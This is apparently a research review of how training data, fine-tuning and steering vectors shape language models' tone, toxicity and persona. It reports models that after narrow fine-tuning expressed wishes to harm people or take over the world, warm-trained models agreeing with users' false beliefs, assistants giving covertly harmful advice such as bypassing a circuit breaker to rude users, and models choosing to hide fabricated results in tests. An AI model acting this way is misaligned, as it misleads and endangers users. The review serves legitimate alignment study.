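Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, measured the toxicity of models trained on rewritten text. Their method, HSPD, uses a model to rewrite hate speech. At each step, software compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of a small model trained on the original hate speech, and makes the words that the small model favours less likely. It then chooses among several drafts by weighing a low toxicity score against closeness to the original meaning.

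The team fine-tuned four existing models on the rewrites and had each write 25 continuations of every ToxiGen prompt. The chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 0.59 to 0.16 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.54 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL. When the team produced the rewrites by prompting alone, without intervening during writing, the figure for GPT2-XL fell only to 0.48, so the thoroughness of the rewriting made a large difference.

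The quality of the writing fell. The perplexity of Llama 2's continuations, as measured by Llama 2, rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and the share of distinct word pairs fell by half. Shao and colleagues warn that strong detoxification can also weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity, which a model may need to understand trolling or distress. They used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the rewrites and to score the final models, so the models may partly have learned to avoid words that Detoxify scores as toxic. Shao's team present HSPD as a way to clean pretraining data, but all four models had already been pretrained on ordinary web text, so the experiment is evidence about fine-tuning on clean text and doesn't show what would happen if a model never saw the hostile text.

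### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies disappears when models are compared at the same stage of training. Before any post-training, hostile data made models worse. Longpre's filters reduced toxic output, Trhlik's removals reduced stereotyping, and adding 4chan text made Li's model more toxic. Longpre and Li also found that toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity. Recognition and output are separate measures, and a model can easily become both better at spotting abuse and more likely to produce it.

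The main dispute is about what happens after post-training, which almost no experiment except Li's has tested. None of the removal studies included preference training afterwards, so they can't contradict the DPO result. But Li's team claims to have settled the question, and one small model is weak evidence for that. Their post-training was also modest, since SFT and DPO barely made the clean model less toxic. A modern assistant goes through far more preference training, which could suppress open abuse so thoroughly that the base model it started from hardly matters.

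Li's result may also not hold at larger scale. The toy network suggests that a concept becomes entangled when examples of it are scarce. In Li's 10% mixture, the 4chan text came to roughly 2 billion tokens. The full Olmo 3 corpus probably contains far more than that in harmful documents, so adding more might not help a model trained on it. For a large developer, Li's result is a stronger argument against filtering too severely than for adding 4chan text.

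### Labelling text instead of removing it

Developers can also keep hostile text and label it. If they label every passage in the training data "good" or "bad", the model learns the two styles separately instead of only a mixture. A developer can then place "good" before each reply to draw on that style alone. The model still learns from the hostile text, including how to recognise it. However, it can also write hostile text, and anyone able to supply the "bad" label could make it do so.

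Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested labelling on models of 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. Detoxify scored every sentence, and a special token before each one marked it as good or bad. Labelling whole documents worked less well. For forum text, sentence-level labels have an advantage over page-level filtering because they can mark a single cruel comment in a friendly thread.

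When the models wrote without a prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after training with labels. Labelling also led to less toxic text than filtering and three other methods, and kept the model closer to GPT-3. The team used closeness to GPT-3 as a stand-in for general ability.

Korbak and colleagues also pretrained models in the ordinary way and added the labels only for the last 1.6 billion tokens (about half the run) or the last 330 million. These models remained much more toxic than the one trained with labels from the start. The team conclude that it is better to teach a model the distinction early than to let it learn unwanted behaviour and then try to remove it.

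Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, scored passages of 2,000 tokens with Perspective and compared two kinds of plain-English label. MEDA adds a short score, such as "toxicity: 0.5" for a toxic passage and "toxicity: 0.1" for a harmless one. INST adds a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." They left about two-thirds of passages unlabelled under INST, and more under MEDA, so that the models also learned to write without labels. For comparison, they trained models on a filtered corpus in which they replaced passages that scored 0.5 or higher with harmless ones.

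The filtered models, which had up to 1.3 billion parameters, were on average 17% less likely than ordinary ones to write at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts at a prompt. INST models were 61% less likely to do so when the prompt began with the label for non-toxic text. They were also about 1.3% better at detecting offensive language, whereas Longpre's team had found that filtering made models worse at this.

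However, most of the benefit depended on including the label in the prompt. Without it, the reduction for INST was about 54 percentage points smaller, which would make it smaller than the reduction from filtering. A company that controls the prompt can always add the label, but it can't do this when people download the model and run it themselves.

Li's team later tried both kinds of label, INST and MEDA, on their own corpus. INST cut the ToxiGen score from 41.40 to 18.99 but hardly changed the *RealToxicityPrompts* score (31.15 to 30.09). MEDA did slightly worse than INST on ToxiGen and slightly better on *RealToxicityPrompts*. C4 may have contained too little toxic text for the model to learn much from the "toxic" label.

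Labelling also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier misses the live-update joke, filtering just leaves the joke in the corpus, but labelling teaches the model that the joke is an example of the style developers want.

### Adding reflections to harmful documents

A label marks a passage as bad but includes no explanation. Minder and colleagues scored 500 billion tokens of Dolma 3 for harm so that they could add comments to the text, a method they call Synthetic Persona Pretraining. A language model read part of a document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, guided by a constitution (a written statement of values). The team inserted the reflection into the document after a special token that stands for the assistant. They did this for every harmful document and an equal amount of harmless text, about 10% of all documents. The reflections average 53 tokens and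 make up about 0.5% of the training text.

To give an invented example, a reflection after the live-update joke might read, "This person is frightened, and the reply makes fun of them. I would ask whether they are safe." The model still learns to predict the joke, but it also learns a second voice that disapproves of it, and post-training then attaches the Assistant to that voice. This directly applies the persona selection model, since the desired character already exists when post-training selects one.

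The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on the whole 500 billion tokens. One version had no reflections, and another learned nothing from the harmful documents, which is equivalent to filtering them out. The team then gave all versions the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, in which a model guided by the constitution had rewritten the replies to express the same persona.

The models with reflections throughout pretraining followed the constitution best. On moral dilemmas not used in training, they chose the misaligned option about 18 percentage points less often than the version without reflections. Plain filtering produced no such improvement. At a smaller scale, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, the gain from reflections on the same dilemmas was only about two percentage points.

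In one comparison, the team kept the reflections but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents, and most of the improvement in following the constitution disappeared. Reflections in the third person, or plain summaries, were no better. The model seems to have benefited from learning the harmful text and the objection to it together, which supports Li's broader point that some exposure to such text is useful. However, the comparison used the smaller models and concerns values rather than toxic output.

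The benefits also depended on the SFT data. The models lost much of their gain on the dilemmas when the team used the original replies from the SFT datasets, which did not express the persona. Further training on chemistry texts weakened every model's values, although the models with reflections from the start kept their lead. Mixing in 5% of the earlier safety data largely restored the values.

In these tests, the model chooses between options such as reporting that trial results were fabricated and hiding the fabrication. None of the tests measures tone. A model could learn to make honest choices and still be sarcastic to anxious people, unless its constitution and reflections also covered tone.

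### Whether pretraining content survives post-training

*Alignment Pretraining* found that changes to pretraining data can still affect a model's behaviour after post-training. It compared 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI systems in their pretraining data. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned option in 34% of the test scenarios. The rate was 9% for a model whose training text also included synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the total.

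The effect of adding bad examples was similar to that in Li's experiment. On a multiple-choice test, a model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs chose misaligned actions more often than the ordinary model before post-training (51% against 45%), but less often afterwards. The paper suggests, as Li's team did, that a behaviour is easier to train away when the model has learned it clearly. The result makes the reversal less likely to be peculiar to 4chan, although choosing a misaligned action on a test is very different from insulting someone.

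The two recent studies got different results from adding material late in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding the good examples only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. Minder's team found that adding reflections only at the end made the model more resistant to harmful requests but did not improve its choices in moral dilemmas. The difference may come from the material, since the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* describe AIs facing many of the situations in the test, while Minder's reflections comment on ordinary web pages. The timing matters to developers because they can add a late stage to a model they already have, but including reflections from the start means paying for a new pretraining run.

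## Fine-tuning experiments: choosing one style over another

Changing a model's tone after pretraining takes far fewer resources than changing its pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning on a few hundred or a few thousand replies can make an assistant warmer, calmer or crueller, but it often changes other behaviour unintentionally.

### From a description to a ranked pair

Developers usually begin with a written description of the character they want. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) quotes two examples: OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, which called for "empathetic" and "engaging" models, and Anthropic's 2024 post on Claude's character, which described a "warm relationship" with users. These words alone don't specify what an assistant should do when comforting someone would mean agreeing with a mistake.

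A trait description is more precise when it also covers what the trait is not. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has a card for each of five undesirable personas. The card for "impolite" includes a desirable counterpart, "respectful", and the cards exclude features that people might confuse with the trait, such as directness. Without that exclusion, a rater could easily mark a blunt correction as an insult.

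The description then guides the example replies for SFT and the ranked pairs for preference training. Suppose a user writes, "I am about to have an anxiety attack. My chest is tight, but if it's my heart I can just cough hard until it stops." Coughing does not stop a heart attack. These are four possible replies:

| Type | Reply |
|---|---|
| Warm and accurate | "That sounds frightening. Coughing won't stop a heart attack, so if this could be your heart, please call an ambulance now. Is anyone with you?" |
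| Warm but flattering | "That sounds frightening, and you're handling it so well. Coughing is a great plan." |
| Curt | "Coughing doesn't stop heart attacks. If it could be your heart, call an ambulance." |
| Mocking | "Thanks for the live update. Let us know how the coughing goes." |

A reward model typically assumes that the chance of a rater choosing reply A over reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

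P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The model learns only from the differences between the two ranked replies, because anything they share cancels out. If a rater ranks the warm, accurate reply above the flattering one, the model learns to correct the mistake, since both replies are sympathetic. If the rater ranks it above the curt reply, the model learns to be sympathetic, since both are correct. It may also learn to write longer replies, because the warm one is longer.

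Ranking the flattering reply above the curt one is the dangerous choice, because it teaches the model that comfort matters more than being right. A tired rater who doesn't know the medical facts could easily make that choice. If raters prefer flattery to curtness 60% of the time, the reward gap is only 0.41, but under the idealised formula for preference training, with β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the flattering reply relative to the curt one by about 58.

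Nearly every rater would put the mocking reply last. Ranking the warm, accurate reply above it doesn't show which difference mattered, because the two differ in sympathy, accuracy and hostility. Ranking the flattering reply above the mocking one discourages mockery but rewards a false statement. Ranking the curt reply above the mocking one teaches accuracy and civility more clearly, without pushing the model towards warmth.

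Training a model to prefer curt replies to flattering ones teaches accuracy, but it may also teach coldness. *FIGS* (2026) found this side effect with prompts rather than fine-tuning. It tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for failing to give users appropriate validation. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Seven of the eight failed to give appropriate validation at most 5.5% of the time. A prompt to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but validation failures rose significantly in seven. In a smaller test with four assistants, an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of them colder. A training set needs pairs in which the preferred reply is both warm and accurate, because teaching one quality doesn't seem to teach the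 other.

### Which kind of empathy reduces toxicity

An early experiment tested whether training on empathetic text would make a model less toxic. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data*, used a method called DExperts, which leaves the main model alone and adjusts its output with two smaller influences. An "expert" model has been through fine-tuning on harmless text and an "anti-expert" on toxic text. At each step, every possible next token gets the score

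z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

where z is the main model's score, z⁺ the expert's, z⁻ the anti-expert's, and α is 2. Tokens that the expert favours and the anti-expert doesn't become more likely.

The original expert was trained on 2.3 million lines of non-toxic comments. Lahnala's team trained new experts on as few as 7,500 of those lines, which a classifier had selected for the three EPITOME mechanisms: emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations. The main model then generated 25 continuations of each of 10,000 prompts, and Perspective scored them.

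| Text used to train the expert | Lines | Chance of at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Explorations | 7,500 | 9.9% |
| Interpretations | 7,500 | 14.9% |
| Random non-toxic lines | 7,500 | 16.8% |
| Emotional reactions | 7,500 | 17.3% |
| All non-toxic lines | 2.3 million | 13.3% |

Fine-tuning on explorations, which ask about what the other person has not said, helped most. It worked better than fine-tuning on a data set 300 times larger. Expressions of warmth and concern helped no more than lines picked at random. Lahnala and colleagues had expected something like this, because people who feel strongly for one side of a quarrel may become hostile to the other. The Blender chatbot behaved similarly when it sided with users who were insulting someone.

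Explorations are mostly questions, and it may be harder to insult someone while asking what happened, which could also explain the lower toxicity. The outputs were also shorter, averaging 13.5 tokens against 17.3 for the original method, although they were less toxic at nearly every length. Perplexity rose from 32 to 75, but two human annotators found the text more fluent and less toxic than that of the model trained on random lines. The comments came without the posts they answered, so the classifier could detect empathetic wording but not whether it suited the poster's situation.

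### What warmth costs

Emotional warmth did little to reduce toxicity in that experiment, and later work found that it can make a model less accurate. Ibrahim's team took 1,617 conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to be warmer without changing its content. They used expressions of empathy, informal language, inclusive pronouns and validation as markers of warmth. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, and human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

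Across four sets of questions with checkable answers, the warm models' error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates of between 4% and 35%. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The study's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes harder conditions or particular models.

The gap in error rates between warm models and the originals widened to 11.9 percentage points when the user's message also expressed sadness, but was only 5.2 points when users expressed deference towards the model. Adding a false belief to the question ("I think the answer is London") produced a gap of 11 points, or 12.1 if the message was also emotional. The Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives an example in which most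 models call coughing as a remedy for a heart attack a hoax, whereas a warm model might call it "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics tests, apart from Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Asking for warmth in the prompt instead of training for it caused smaller and less consistent losses.

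The most important control used the same conversations with cold, concise replies. The error rates of three models fine-tuned on these ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier preprint of the study, used this control on only two models. Ibrahim's team acknowledge that cold and warm replies can differ in more than warmth, but the result still suggests that fine-tuning on these conversations need not reduce accuracy.

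Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. They rebuilt the data set at about ten times the size and fine-tuned three small models on it. They also trained each model on the original ChatGPT replies, with the tone unchanged, and this alone caused much of the decline.

| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Original replies | Warm rewrites |
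|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, common falsehoods | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B, common falsehoods | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, common falsehoods | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B, trivia | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, trivia | 49% | 35% | 44% |

Warm rewriting did no extra harm on questions about common falsehoods. It lowered two models' trivia scores by another four points each, but DeepSeek did much better on trivia with the warm replies than with the originals. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

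This is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the effect that Ibrahim's team attribute to warmth, but it doesn't explain why their cold models stayed accurate. GPT-4o may have improved the old ChatGPT replies when it rewrote them, making the cold rewrites better training data than the originals. Some of the team's models were also much larger, and larger models may lose less accuracy from a small amount of fine-tuning.

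Shi's experiment is weaker evidence about sycophancy, where Ibrahim found some of the largest effects. Before any fine-tuning, the three models already gave the sycophantic answer at least 93% of the time on Shi's sycophancy test, so training for warmth could hardly raise the rate.

Shi's follow-up partly supports Ibrahim. The team built 4,803 training examples that matched the tests and had GPT-4o answer them in two ways. One set was warm throughout. The other varied by subject: direct for mathematics, firm where the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most accuracy scores now held up after training on either set. But on a test of whether models stand by their own beliefs under pressure, all three models scored lower with uniform warmth than with varied tone or before training. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27% with uniform warmth, and to 42% with varied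 tone. In a single preliminary run, reinforcement learning that rewarded empathy also reduced honesty and factual recall.

The evidence on safety is also mixed. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that generic warmth training weakened safety, whereas Ibrahim found no change in refusals. Uniform warmth probably does some harm of its own, mostly when a user is wrong or under strain, and part of the loss in the original study may come from the fine-tuning data. A developer can reduce both problems by training on varied, relevant examples. It is possible to write a warm, accurate reply to the coughing user, but harder to get enough replies like it into the training data.

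### How narrow training brings back a hostile character

Fine-tuning can also make an assistant hostile by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the replies contained security flaws. The resulting model expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world when asked about unrelated subjects. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment. None of the training data was about harming people in general, and much of it would pass a toxicity filter because it was code.

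According to the persona account, the model has learned what sort of character would give such answers. Marks and colleagues reason that someone who slips flaws into a stranger's code is more likely to be malicious and less likely to be a competent, ethical assistant. Other traits can spread the same way. In another experiment they cite, a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds began claiming that the United States had 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

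To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds are 1,000 to one against the Assistant being malicious, and that a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as an honest one to add a security flaw nobody requested. After three independent examples of such flaws, the odds are even. If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a class on security, an honest programmer would be about as likely as a malicious one to write it, so the odds would stay near 1,000 to one.

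In inoculation prompting, developers keep the bad replies but change the training prompts to ask for those replies. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained this way on the same insecure code does not become broadly misaligned. The method could also help with tone. If a developer wants an assistant that can write heckling for a comedy script, the training prompts should ask for heckling, because insults in answer to ordinary questions would suggest that the Assistant itself is a heckler.

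OpenAI also found that a small amount of further fine-tuning on good data was enough to reverse emergent misalignment, even when the data was unrelated to the original bad examples. In their written reasoning, some of the misaligned reasoning models had described themselves as having a "bad boy persona", which fits the persona account well.

Owain Evans, whose group discovered the effect, is more cautious about the remedies. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, Evans tested diluting the bad data with good data, corrective fine-tuning, and prompts that give an innocent explanation. He concluded that common remedies may hide misalignment instead of removing it. If he is right, polite answers to ordinary test questions are poor evidence that the hostile character is gone.

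Rude language can have a similar effect even when the advice is sound. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* used a model to rewrite helpful answers with plenty of swearing but the same advice. Two other models then removed any answers that seemed misaligned in other ways, leaving about 2,000. Fine-tuning a model on these changed its behaviour well beyond its vocabulary, and the resulting persona differed from the one produced by insecure code. This makes sense if the model associates heavy swearing with a particular sort of person, not necessarily the sort who sabotages software.

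The same post reports that commercial models marked down profane answers even when told to judge only the content. Developers often use such models to rank replies, so a useful answer that contains a swear word could rank below a worse one that doesn't.

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes a similar informal test with crude but harmless replies about excrement. These replies caused more misalignment than a control set did, but they also started with a higher loss, roughly 6 nats per token against 3. Part of the effect might therefore come from pushing a model hard towards any text to which it assigns very low probability, whether or not the text suggests a bad character. Both tests are small, but they give reason to doubt that a developer can make an assistant rude without changing anything else about it.

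### Traits from human characters in stories

The hostile examples so far were all replies by the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) tested whether an assistant would pick up traits from human characters in fiction. The main experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for everyday advice. In some, the person asking suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper responds with subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. This resembles covert trolling because it works only if the target believes the help is sincere.

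The fine-tuned model then chatted with simulated users about new subjects, such as home safety and medicine. When 100 of its training stories (1.7%) were harmful, it gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite user. In one example, the assistant gave safe advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then suggested bypassing the breaker after the user became rude. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

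Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, showed the same pattern but started from a higher rate. In some of the conversations the researchers read, the untrained model dropped its safe advice after an insult, apparently taking the insult as a rejection of that advice. An assistant can therefore give a rude person bad advice because it is too eager to please, and a test of the advice alone won't distinguish this from spite.

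The researchers also mixed 4,000 stories about helpful, polite characters with 4,000 about a contrasting type, such as dismissive ones. Each type had its own odd habit. For example, when told not to do something, the helpful characters began talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers swapped the habits in a second data set, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. Sarcastic characters and saboteurs also had less influence than the helpful ones.

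The model still had the other habit. When a system prompt told the assistant to be dismissive or sarcastic, it switched to the habit of the characters with those traits. Base models fine-tuned on the same stories behaved similarly, so the effect doesn't depend on an existing assistant persona.

Models could pick up traits that the dialogue in the stories didn't reveal. In another set of stories, the helper gave good advice on both spreadsheets and emotional support, but their body language suggested that they preferred one to the other. After training on neutral stories, Kimi K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 43% of the time. It did so 66% of the time after training on stories in which the helper seemed to like spreadsheets, and 16% of the time after stories in which the helper seemed to dislike them.

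*Story Imprinting* suggests that these results may conflict with the persona selection model, because none of the stories is about the Assistant or any other AI. The conflict looks mild, since the theory already holds that the Assistant reuses what the model learned about people. But the results do change which parts of a forum matter for the Assistant's manner. A thread full of obvious trolls might have little effect, while one in which a patient expert finally snaps at a rude beginner might have more. This is a guess about pretraining, because the experiments used thousands of artificial stories in fine-tuning, and in most of the experiments the model learned to write each story as a reply to a user.

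### When post-training makes distress worse

Post-training does not always make a model calmer than its base version. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied replies that sound distressed, a style people often use online that is distinct from both empathy and trolling. They gave models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and rejected every answer, sometimes neutrally and sometimes with sarcasm or abuse. A judge model scored the distress in each reply from 0 to 10.

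Gemma 3 27B often produced distressed responses. After eight turns, more than 70% of its conversations scored 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. In one extreme case, it wrote "IM BREAKING DOWN" followed by a long row of sad faces.

To find out where this came from, the team gave base models and their finished assistants the same half-written replies to continue. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo were broadly similar. From a neutral opening, base Gemma became highly distressed in 2% of continuations and the finished Gemma in 6%, while the finished versions of Qwen and OLMo never did. Post-training evidently made the style more common in Gemma and less common in Qwen and OLMo. The team could not identify the cause because they had no access to Google's training data or intermediate models.

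Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm replies, mixed with ordinary instruction data, did not reduce the distress in the model's replies. Direct preference optimization on 280 pairs, each with a calm reply ranked above a distressed one, cut the share of highly distressed replies from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs were about number puzzles, but the improvement extended to factual questions, opinions and hostile users, with no loss on tests of mathematics, reasoning or emotional understanding.

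The difference is likely because SFT only raises the probability of the calm replies, whereas each DPO pair also shows the model a reply to avoid. Likewise, a few hundred direct comparisons between kind and sarcastic answers might do more to prevent mockery than a collection of kind answers alone.

DPO almost entirely stopped the model from spiraling into distress unprompted, but it didn't teach the model to recover once a spiral had started. When the team began a reply with very distressed text, the model continued in the same style 38% of the time, about as often as the base model.

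### How well a chosen style lasts

The calm that Gemma learned from puzzles carried over to other subjects, but good behaviour often doesn't spread easily. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested older Claude models by putting them in fictional ethical dilemmas. Models trained on situations that closely resembled the test scored better on it but showed no benefit in separate audits. Models trained to give people advice on ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving in the test. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped.

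In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic still wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that work on Claude's character often affects only a narrow range of situations. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, a narrow set of bad examples changed nearly everything. The persona account may explain this difference. A kind reply from an already kind assistant is weak evidence about its character, but a single malicious reply is stronger evidence because it is unexpected. The advice on dilemmas may have worked better because it included reasons, which are more informative about character than another polite answer.

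A more drastic approach removes the unwanted persona from the model's weights. Li and Shi's team call a persona inaccessible if no prompt asking for it, combined with any suitable question, makes the model express it above a small threshold. Their method, PACE, starts with pairs of answers to the same question, one impolite and one respectful. The average difference between the model's activations on the two gives a direction for impoliteness. Training then changes the weights so that, when a prompt asks for rudeness, the model's activations just before it answers move away from that direction and otherwise resemble those before a respectful answer.

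They scored forgetting from 0 (a judge finds the bad persona dominant in every answer) to 100 (the judge finds no trace of it). All the prompts explicitly asked for that persona.

| Model | Impoliteness forgotten, before | After PACE | General ability, before | After PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7 | 100 | 68.7 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.0 | 100 | 68.7 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.0 | 100 | 74.0 | 68.8 |

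Older unlearning methods did worse. Some made the model less likely to repeat particular rude answers, but it was still rude in different wording. Others damaged its writing so badly that a judge could score almost none of it.

The removal also withstood attacks on Llama. An attacking model got five attempts to bring back the persona for each of 50 questions, and the score stayed at 100 for impoliteness and was 99 for apathy. The score for sycophancy fell from 99.5 to 75.5, which suggests that flattery is harder to separate from ordinary helpfulness than rudeness is. Prompts in Chinese, French, Spanish and German did not bring back impoliteness either.

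These attacks all used prompts, but anyone who has downloaded a model can also fine-tune it, which is a harder test of whether the style is gone or just difficult to reach. Removing impoliteness also lowered general ability by about five points in two of the three models. The general tests don't include writing a convincing bully for a novel or recognising a veiled insult, which are the abilities that removing impoliteness seems most likely to damage.

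## Measurements inside models: where the styles are stored

Li and Shi's team could train impoliteness out of a model only because they had found a direction in its activations that corresponds to impoliteness. Other researchers have looked for such directions in finished assistants, in base models and in copies saved partway through pretraining. Their results help show when a model learns a style. If a direction for rudeness exists before post-training starts, for example, post-training didn't create it.

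### How to extract a persona vector

As a model reads or writes, each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to turn a written description of a trait into a direction in the space of these numbers. The method prompts an assistant to show the trait in some replies and its opposite in others. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets.

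Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, rewrote the prompts as stories to continue. For rudeness, the steps were:

1. Write five pairs of opposing descriptions of a character called Alex. In one, Alex "has zero patience for social niceties". In its opposite, Alex is warm, patient and attentive.
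2. Add the start of a situation, such as someone asking Alex to explain something basic again, and let the model continue. Twenty situations and five descriptions make 100 prompts.
3. Have GPT-4.1-mini score each continuation from 0 to 100, once for the intended trait and once for coherence, and discard any that fail to pass 50 on both.
4. Average the activations at one layer over the remaining rude continuations, do the same for the warm ones, and subtract.

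In symbols, with h̄ for an average activation:

v = h̄(rude) − h̄(warm)

To steer a model, the team added this vector to the activations at the same layer while the model wrote:

h ← h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

Here μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so c is the size of the push as a fraction of that length. For rudeness, c was 0.5, a large push. The vector contrasts rude text with warm text rather than neutral text, so steering along it may add hostility, remove warmth, or do both.

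### Rudeness within the first 1% of pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated this procedure on 17 checkpoints (saved copies) of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens into training. They studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. At each checkpoint, they steered the model on 20 neutral situations not used for extraction.

Usable vectors appeared after about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model couldn't write coherently enough or express the traits, so the directions may have formed before the method could detect them. The vector for evil reached its full steering effect almost at once, while humour was barely steerable even at the end.

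For example, one prompt given to the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens described Alex dealing with someone who kept second-guessing his advice. Without steering, the model wrote that Alex would probably give the person the benefit of the doubt. With the impolite vector added, it wrote a character saying "this is stupid". Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on any trait, and neither did vectors built from the same continuations with the labels shuffled. The real vectors had three to ten times the effect of these controls.

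Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, although the directions kept changing as training continued. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining. (A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and unrelated directions have a similarity near 0.) The evil and impolite vectors changed in parallel, so the model may represent the two traits partly together.

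The evil continuations also changed in content, with a growing share involving sadism (harm done for pleasure) early in pretraining. Of the traits in this study, sadism is probably the closest to trolling for amusement.

A trait also has more than one direction. The team extracted separate evil vectors from character descriptions, short dialogues and stories. No two had a cosine similarity above 0.5, yet each made the model more evil in all three kinds of text, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was small enough that it could be due to chance. It is therefore misleading to think of hostility as stored in a single place in the network. Forum threads most resemble the dialogues, but the team tested that format only for evil, not for rudeness.

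Steering towards rudeness became less effective after supervised fine-tuning, which fits the polite tone of its example replies. Steering towards evil and sycophancy had less effect only after DPO, and the final round of reinforcement learning made little further difference.

### What the strength of steering leaves out

It would be easy to read those drops as the assistant becoming less rude and less flattering, but the study measured something else:

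steering effect = trait score with the vector added − trait score without it

If steering raises one model's rudeness score from 2 to 40 and another's from 30 to 50 (invented numbers), the second model has the smaller steering effect (20 against 38), even though it is much ruder to its users without steering. Similarly, a smaller steering effect for sycophancy after DPO could mean that DPO made flattery harder to produce, or that the model already flattered people more without steering.

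The steering effect also doesn't predict how readily a model shows a trait when a prompt asks for it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured this separately and found that some checkpoints rarely wrote in character on request, even though their vectors worked as well as those from later checkpoints. Measuring how often an assistant mocks people unprompted requires giving it ordinary messages and counting the mocking replies.

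Persona vectors can help with this when researchers measure a model's activations along them instead of adding them. Anthropic took this measurement just before a reply, and it predicted whether the reply would show the trait. The company also used the vectors to find conversations that would make a model more evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts if it trained on them. A model acting as a judge had rated some of these conversations harmless. A similar method might find the live-update joke that Perspective misses, but Anthropic tested its method on chatbot conversations, not forum threads.

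### The Assistant Axis

The work above concerns single traits, but in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of the Assistant character as a whole. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including tutor, jester and ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role to get a role vector. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as its ordinary self, minus the average of the role vectors.

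Llama's default Assistant most resembled traits such as patient, diplomatic, generous and supportive, and least resembled edgy, petty, sarcastic and flippant. The Assistants in Gemma and Qwen were less obviously warm. Gemma's was calm and methodical, and Qwen's was pensive and meticulous, though also generous.

Being the Assistant is separate from being warm, however. In every model, the largest difference the team found among roles was between those like the Assistant and fantastical or theatrical ones. In Qwen, a second, smaller difference ran from caregivers and counsellors to hackers and saboteurs. The default Assistant was at one end of the first scale but near neither end of the second.

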